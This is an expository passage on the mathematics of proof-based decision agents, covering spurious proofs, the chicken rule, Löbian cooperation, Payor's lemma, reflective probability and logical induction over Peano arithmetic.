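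An agent can choose by looking for proofs of "A() = a → U() = u" for each action a and taking the action with the highest u. But if the agent doesn't take a, this implication is true for every u. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows how this can lead an agent to choose $5 over $10. Suppose the agent evaluates taking the $10 by first looking for a proof that this would give it $0. If PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then PA also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent finds that proof, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5. So PA proves "if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then it takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5, and since PA is sound, the agent does take it.

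Slepnev's agent, based on an idea developed with Vladimir Nesov, avoids such spurious proofs in three steps:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If there is none for some action, break down.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, also called "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov originally worded it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

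In Newcomb's problem, the code of U is enough to prove that action 1 yields $1,000,000 and action 2 yields $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that action 1 yields $42. The two results for action 1 would together prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent take an action that PA had proved it doesn't take, so PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action, and the agent takes only the second box.

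The chicken rule never fires in reality, but it stops PA from proving which action the agent takes. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent is "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. But Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a class of simple agents without an explicit rule, only one search order guarantees the best action. The agent must first check, for every action, whether PA proves that the action leads to the best possible outcome. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove, spuriously, that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule.

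Soares and Fallenstein use an agent of this type in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The agent considers outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and takes the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. The method is reliable only when the agent applies it to itself. If it is applied to a program that always outputs "Low", it may recommend "Medium" over the better "High", because PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium" and so proves that "Medium" would lead to the best outcome.

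### Models as counterfactual worlds

By the completeness theorem, PA proves A() = a → U() = u exactly when U() = u in every model of PA in which A() = a. So the agent in effect judges each action by the models in which it takes that action. The chicken rule ensures that PA never proves A() ≠ a, so each action has at least one such model. The agent takes only one action in N, so it judges the others entirely by nonstandard models in which A() has a different value than in N.

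Let action 1 be the first action that the rule checks, and let M be a model in which the rule fires for it. Then □(A() ≠ 1) is true in M, and by the derivability condition D3, so is □□(A() ≠ 1). PA proves from the agent's code that □(A() ≠ 1) implies A() = 1, so □(A() = 1) is also true in M. Since □(A() = 1) and □(A() ≠ 1) are both true in M, some number in M encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. Con(PA) is therefore false in M, as it is in the model K from the previous section.

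If there are two actions and the rule fires for the second, the model is instead like J, where PA is consistent but "proves" its own inconsistency. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes in J. This is harmless because U's code sets the payoff to $1,000 in every model where the agent takes both.

The oddity does matter when another program's behaviour also depends on what is provable. Suppose two agents use the chicken rule in a Prisoner's Dilemma where exploiting the other player yields 5 and being exploited yields 0, but one checks "defect" first and the other checks "cooperate" first. In K every sentence is provable, so the first agent defects and the second cooperates. The only payoff the first agent could prove for defecting is therefore 5. If it proved this, it would defect, and the second agent would have to cooperate. But the only payoff the second agent could prove for cooperating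 is 0, and defecting always yields more than that, so it would never choose to cooperate. The first agent therefore can't prove any payoff for defecting and breaks down, even though two copies of either agent would cooperate.

### A problem where the agent chooses wrongly

The next example has only one agent. Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. If a₁ means "the agent takes action 1", then the best outcome is a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁ and the worst is a₁ ∧ □¬a₁.

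PA proves only true sentences, so an agent that really takes action 1 gets the best outcome. But the agent that searches from best to worst takes action 2:

1. PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so the search never gets as far as the worst outcome. The agent can take action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome or proves that it leads to the middle one.
2. Let χ be the sentence a₁ → □¬a₁, and suppose that PA proves χ. Then PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.
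3. If the agent nevertheless takes action 1, then by step 1 PA also proves that action 1 leads to a different outcome. Both can hold only if PA proves ¬a₁. So χ is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □χ → χ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves χ.
5. If the agent took action 1, then by χ PA would prove that it doesn't, and PA would be unsound. So the agent takes action 2.

The agent makes this mistake because action 1 has the worst outcome in every world it consults. It takes action 1 in exactly those models in which PA is inconsistent, and in all of them a nonstandard number encodes a proof that it doesn't take action 1. The world we care about, which is like N except that the agent takes action 1, is not among them.

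This failure may not be so bad, since every agent does badly on some problems. For example, an "evil" problem can punish whatever action a particular agent takes and reward any agent that acts differently. The failure also depends on the agent's use of PA. An agent that searches for proofs in PA + Con(PA) takes action 1 here and gets the best outcome, although one can devise a similar problem for that agent too. A theorem shows that agents with strong enough proof systems do as well as possible on problems where the outcome provably depends only on the action taken. The problem above probably falls outside that theorem, since its outcome also depends on what PA proves.

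These replies excuse the low payoff but don't address the faulty counterfactual. On an evil problem, the agent is right that it would still be punished if it acted differently. If a problem rewards action 1 only when PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof about either action, which at least reveals its ignorance. In the example above, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action and doesn't prove that the agent avoids either. By its own standards, the agent knows everything relevant, yet it is wrong about action 1.

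### Agents with limited time

Real agents have no halting oracle and can search only finitely many proofs, which might seem to remove all these difficulties. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a PA proof of length at most k". For each fixed k, PA proves □ₖφ → φ, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs. If one of them is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ and hence the implication. If none is, PA can check each one and so refute □ₖφ. In any model of PA, a proof whose length is at most an ordinary number is itself ordinary, so nonstandard proofs cannot make □ₖφ true.

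However, the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with k, so the case-by-case proof may be far too long for an agent that can search only up to length k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether a proof system can show, within a length budget of k, that a false sentence has no proof that short. PA proves the general statement that □ₖφ → φ for all k only if it proves φ, because that statement is equivalent to □φ → φ. An agent that doesn't know its successor's budget therefore faces the original obstacle.

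Consider a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when it proves that the opponent cooperates. Two copies of this program cooperate, which is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other. To see why they cooperate, let φ be "both cooperate". PA proves □φ → φ, since a proof of φ is enough to make both programs cooperate, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. Andrew Critch used a bounded form of Löb's theorem to extend this argument to programs that search only proofs of length at most k, and found that two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

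Duclaux and colleagues verified results of this kind in the proof-checking language Lean. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, their theorem states that dependence. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses how large k must be as an open problem and adds that a condition in Critch's theorem still needs to be established for a specific proof system. The bounded results involve no nonstandard proofs, so nonstandard models can't explain them, but the self-referential argument still applies.

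### After 2016

The Löbian obstacle was a major topic at MIRI from roughly 2011 to 2016. It became less central after the invention of logical induction, which assigns probabilities to sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Some later work replaces Löb's theorem with a similar result named after James Payor. Payor's lemma states that if PA proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then PA proves φ. The proof is short:

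1. φ → (□φ → φ), by propositional logic.
2. □φ → □(□φ → φ), from line 1, because anything that follows from a provable sentence is provable.
3. □φ → φ, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□φ → φ), from line 3 by D1.
5. φ, from line 4 and the assumption.

For provability in PA, the lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem. But its proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor D3, so it might also apply to agents that act on probabilities. If we read □φ as "φ has probability at least 0.9", D3 may fail, because an agent can give φ a high probability without being confident that it does so. Line 2 still works, because a sentence is never more probable than its logical consequences. A group of agents might then cooperate if each is confident enough that their confidence in cooperation would lead to cooperation.

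## Probabilities for unproved sentences of arithmetic

An agent that acts on probabilities needs one for every sentence it hasn't yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output. The computer's input may depend on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know the program and its input but not have worked out the result, as when the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. The second kind is logical uncertainty, and we can reduce it just by thinking.

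Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If arithmetic proves that a certain digit of a number is even, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is even, so this must have probability 1 before anyone has done the calculation. Probabilities that obey this law describe a reasoner who already knows everything the axioms prove, and only sentences that the axioms leave undecided can have probabilities other than 0 and 1.

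### Coherent probabilities over PA

A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent over PA if it satisfies two conditions:

- If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Every such P is a probability distribution over the complete consistent extensions of PA, which are the consistent theories that include PA and contain, for each sentence, either the sentence or its negation. We can draw one at random by going through all sentences in order, adding each sentence φ with its probability under P conditional on the earlier choices, and otherwise adding "not φ". The finished theory contains φ with probability P(φ).

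*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) states the same fact in terms of models. Each extension has a model, and two models belong to the same extension if they agree on every sentence. So P is a distribution over models, grouped by which sentences are true in them. N and its ultrapower are in the same group, since both are models of true arithmetic. Every other extension contains a sentence that is false in N, so it has only nonstandard models.

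For example, let φ(n) be "n does not encode a PA proof of a contradiction", and let K again be a model of PA in which Con(PA) is false. Let P give probability 1/2 to true arithmetic and 1/2 to the theory of K, the set of all sentences true in K. PA proves φ(n) for each ordinary n, so each of these sentences and any finite conjunction of them has probability 1. But P(Con(PA)) is 1/2, because in K a nonstandard number encodes a proof of a contradiction. Checking more numbers can't change this value, because both theories give the same result for every check.

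### The Gaifman condition

In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that excludes this example:

P(∀x φ(x)) = the limit of P(φ(0) ∧ ... ∧ φ(n)) as n grows

Here the limit is 1, so P(Con(PA)) must also be 1. The idea behind the condition is that someone who has seen every instance of a generalisation should believe it.

In arithmetic, however, the condition removes all uncertainty. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent P satisfying it gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true in N and 0 to every sentence that is false there:

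1. PA proves or refutes every sentence that a program can check, so P gives these the right values.
2. Suppose P gives the right value to φ(n) for each ordinary n. If all of these sentences are true, every finite conjunction of them has probability 1, so ∀x φ(x) does too. If one is false, every conjunction that includes it has probability 0, so ∀x φ(x) has probability 0.
3. "There is an x such that φ(x)" is the negation of a "for all" sentence, so P gives it the right value too. Adding quantifiers one at a time covers every sentence of arithmetic.

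By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the numbers that encode true sentences. If True(x) were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true. A formula that defined P would also define truth, so this P is not arithmetically definable and therefore not computable.

Some frameworks impose the Gaifman condition without stating it. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir added empirical predicates to arithmetic, so that a sentence could describe the colour of the fiftieth swan. They interpreted the whole language over N, and Mercier and colleagues show that fixing the domain in this way entails the condition. If every object has a numeral, then "there is an x such that φ(x)" is true exactly when φ(n) is true for some ordinary n. The probability of the existential sentence is therefore the limit of the probabilities of the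 finite disjunctions. P can still assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to sentences about swans, but it must assign 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem with definability. They proposed calling P definable if its values on quantifier-free empirical sentences are definable, since these values determine the rest. Mercier and colleagues reply that such sentences use no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so the proposal defeats the purpose of having a language that includes arithmetic.

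### Definable but not computable

P can be definable if it only has to respect provability in PA. One construction goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it. A halting oracle can decide each step. The result is a complete consistent extension of PA, and we can give its members probability 1 and all other sentences 0. Averaging several such assignments gives intermediate values. These probabilities are limit-computable, meaning that a program can output a sequence of guesses that converges to P(φ). But the guesses come with no bound on their error, and Mercier and colleagues consider this kind of computability too weak for practical use.

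They also show that no coherent P is computable. If one were, a program could take each sentence φ in turn and choose whichever of φ and "not φ" it first found to have positive probability together with its earlier choices. These choices would form a computable complete consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

Tarski's theorem also implies that an arithmetically definable P must give true arithmetic probability zero. Suppose it gave true arithmetic a positive probability p. As we conjoin more and more true sentences, the probability of the conjunction falls towards p, so some finite conjunction σ of truths has probability below 2p. True arithmetic then accounts for more than half the probability of σ. So a sentence φ is true exactly when P(φ | σ) is above 1/2, which would define truth. The earlier example, which gave true arithmetic probability 1/2,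 is therefore not definable. A definable P can still give Con(PA) probability 1/2 or even 1, but all its probability is on theories that are wrong about some other sentence.

### Which requirement to give up

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) kept the Gaifman condition so that evidence could confirm universal hypotheses. They also considered requiring that every sentence with a model have positive probability, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The two requirements conflict. In arithmetic, for example, "not Con(PA)" has a model, but the Gaifman condition gives it probability 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore weakened the second requirement and constructed probabilities that satisfy both the weaker version and the Gaifman condition. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Will Sawin and Abram Demski later showed that this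 proposal has no computable approximation.

In a 2013 report that MIRI released in December 2014, Sawin and Demski also examined the more modest goal of having a program's probabilities converge to 1 on every true sentence of the form "for every x, C", where a program can check C. Con(PA) is one such sentence. If a program achieves this and its probabilities have some plausible coherence properties, the probabilities of some true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that C" must converge to values arbitrarily close to 0.

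A false sentence of the longer form always contradicts some true sentence of the shorter form, so its probability goes to 0. Suppose the probabilities of the true sentences of the longer form all stayed above some fixed ε. A program could then output "true" whenever the current probability was above ε/2, and its output would eventually settle on the right answer for every sentence of that form. No program can do this, because the sentences include "program n halts on every input" for each n. So if a computable method's probabilities go to 1 on all true sentences of the shorter form, they must become arbitrarily low on some true sentences of the longer form.

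### A probability that describes itself

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences. Let Pr be the new symbol, and let P be the actual assignment of probabilities, which now covers sentences containing Pr. The reflection principle requires that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

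if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1

Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), illustrates the principle with a sentence W equivalent to "Pr(W) < 0.3". If P(W) were below 0.3, the principle would give W probability 1, and if it were above 0.3, probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) is exactly 0.3. The principle also gives probability 1 to "Pr(W) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001", and the same holds for any narrower interval around 0.3. But "Pr(W) = 0.3" can't have probability 1, because W would then have probability 0. P assigns 30% probability to Pr(W) being very slightly below 0.3 and 70% to it being at least 0.3.

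The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It maps each coherent P to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement "a < Pr(φ) < b" that is correct for P. This set always has at least one member, and any weighted average of two members is also a member. The theorem then implies that some P belongs to its own set. The proof doesn't provide a way to compute P. Yudkowsky cautioned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved.

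Reflection also doesn't guarantee good decisions. A commenter on the announcement described a sentence H, equivalent to "Pr(H) < 0.1", and a choice between two actions. The first always yields 5, and the second yields 10 if H is false and nothing if it is true. H has probability 0.1, so the second action has expected value 9. But a coherent, reflective P can assign probability 0 to the agent taking the second action and a high probability to H conditional on taking it. The agent then chooses the first action. Fallenstein had run into similar problems and noted that the reflection principle need not hold conditional on an action that the agent doesn't take.

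### Why standard theories have probability zero

Call a complete theory in the extended language standard if it contains true arithmetic and if Pr behaves in it like a function that gives each sentence an ordinary real number. A later theorem states that a coherent, reflective P gives probability zero to any set of standard theories. The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1":

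1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By the reflection principle, "Pr(G) < 1" has probability 1. This sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. Therefore P(G) = 1.
2. For each ordinary n ≥ 1, P(G) is above 1 − 1/n. By the reflection principle, "Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n" has probability 1.
3. There are only countably many of these statements, and P comes from a countably additive measure on theories. So with probability 1, a theory drawn at random contains all of them, as well as G.
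4. According to such a theory, Pr(G) is less than 1 but greater than 1 − 1/n for every ordinary n. No real number meets this description, so the theory isn't standard.

In a model of such a theory, the gap between Pr(G) and 1 is positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. The model also contains a number m with 1/m smaller than the gap. This m is larger than every ordinary number, so it is nonstandard.

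These models may still agree with N on all of arithmetic. The existence proof works even if the base theory is true arithmetic, and then P gives the right value to every sentence that doesn't contain Pr. Only the models' interpretation of Pr is wrong. For example, G is true in them although P(G) is actually 1.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* shows that a formula of arithmetic can replace the new symbol. The construction borrows the idea of the chicken rule. The program first uses a halting oracle to check whether the base theory refutes any finite description of the program's own output. If it does, the program produces the output described. A sound base theory therefore can't rule out any finite pattern of probabilities. In this version, G is a sentence of arithmetic that has probability 1 although it is false in N.

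### Giving up countable additivity

Step 3 of the proof depends on countable additivity. If we require only finite additivity, we can put all the probability on standard theories. We start with a coherent, reflective P whose base theory is the set of sentences that belong to every standard theory. We then define the measure of the set of standard theories containing φ to be P(φ). This measure is finitely additive and satisfies a version of the reflection principle.

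But a measure that is only finitely additive behaves strangely. The set of standard theories that contain G has measure 1, and so does the set of those that contain "Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n", for each n. No standard theory belongs to all of these sets. So the statements in any finite list of these are all true with probability 1, although the whole infinite list can't be true. We also lose the usual limit theorems of probability, which rely on countable additivity. Hutter and colleagues mention the counterargument that experience is always finite, but they keep countable additivity because it makes results about learning in the limit much easier to prove.

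Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, compare similar options as systems of axioms for a probability that applies to sentences about itself. One system requires only finite additivity. The other adds a version of the Gaifman condition and is consistent but ω-inconsistent, so it has only nonstandard models. For plain arithmetic, by contrast, the Gaifman condition eliminates every theory except that of N.

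### Logical induction

All the probabilities above describe a reasoner who has finished thinking, but logical induction also covers the earlier stages. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), as the price of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, while a theorem prover works through the consequences of PA. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy generated by a polynomial-time program makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such prices and prove that they converge to a coherent probability P∞.

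This limit gives a positive probability to "not Con(PA)". Suppose a trader starts with $1 and buys shares in that sentence, spending 50 cents when the price falls below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. Each purchase gets at least one share, so if the price went to 0, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares for a total of $1. PA never refutes "not Con(PA)", so as far as PA can show, every share might still pay out. The strategy would therefore count as making unlimited profits, which the definition forbids. The same argument applies to Con(PA), so the limiting probability of Con(PA) is strictly between 0 and 1, but it is not guaranteed to be high.

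However, for any computable function f, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. If f grows quickly, the inductor becomes confident long before it could check every proof of that length. It also quickly learns to distrust inconsistent theories, even if their shortest contradictions are very long, so it isn't simply assuming that every theory is consistent.

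For a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA, P∞ assigns probability 0 to halting by any particular standard time but positive probability to halting at some time. All of that positive probability is on models in which the machine halts at a nonstandard time.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the probability is used for. The 2024 paper *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* points out that a market that paid out on a sentence only when someone proved it would measure provability. Both Con(PA) and its negation would then be worthless, since PA proves neither. In logical induction their prices add up to 1 in the limit, but no theorem of PA settles a bet on either one. A positive price for "not Con(PA)" is therefore not a prediction that anyone will find a contradiction.

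Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence consistent with PA gives a logical inductor for PA plus that sentence. This lets a reasoner explore any new axiom consistent with PA, which would be impossible if some of these sentences had probability 0.

The limit is too cautious, though, as a degree of belief about the ordinary numbers. We have good reason to believe Con(PA), but more computation will not bring the inductor's probability up to 1. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom fixes this case, but the same problem then arises for the consistency of the enlarged theory. The Gaifman condition would solve the problem in every case, but no computable sequence of probabilities can converge to a coherent limit that satisfies it.

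The doubt is harmless for an agent that cares only about what happens before some computable deadline. It could matter to an agent that wants a program never to do something harmful. If the program never does the harmful thing but PA can't prove this, P∞ still assigns a positive probability to the program eventually doing it. An agent that relied on P∞ might use resources to prevent a disaster that happens only at nonstandard times.
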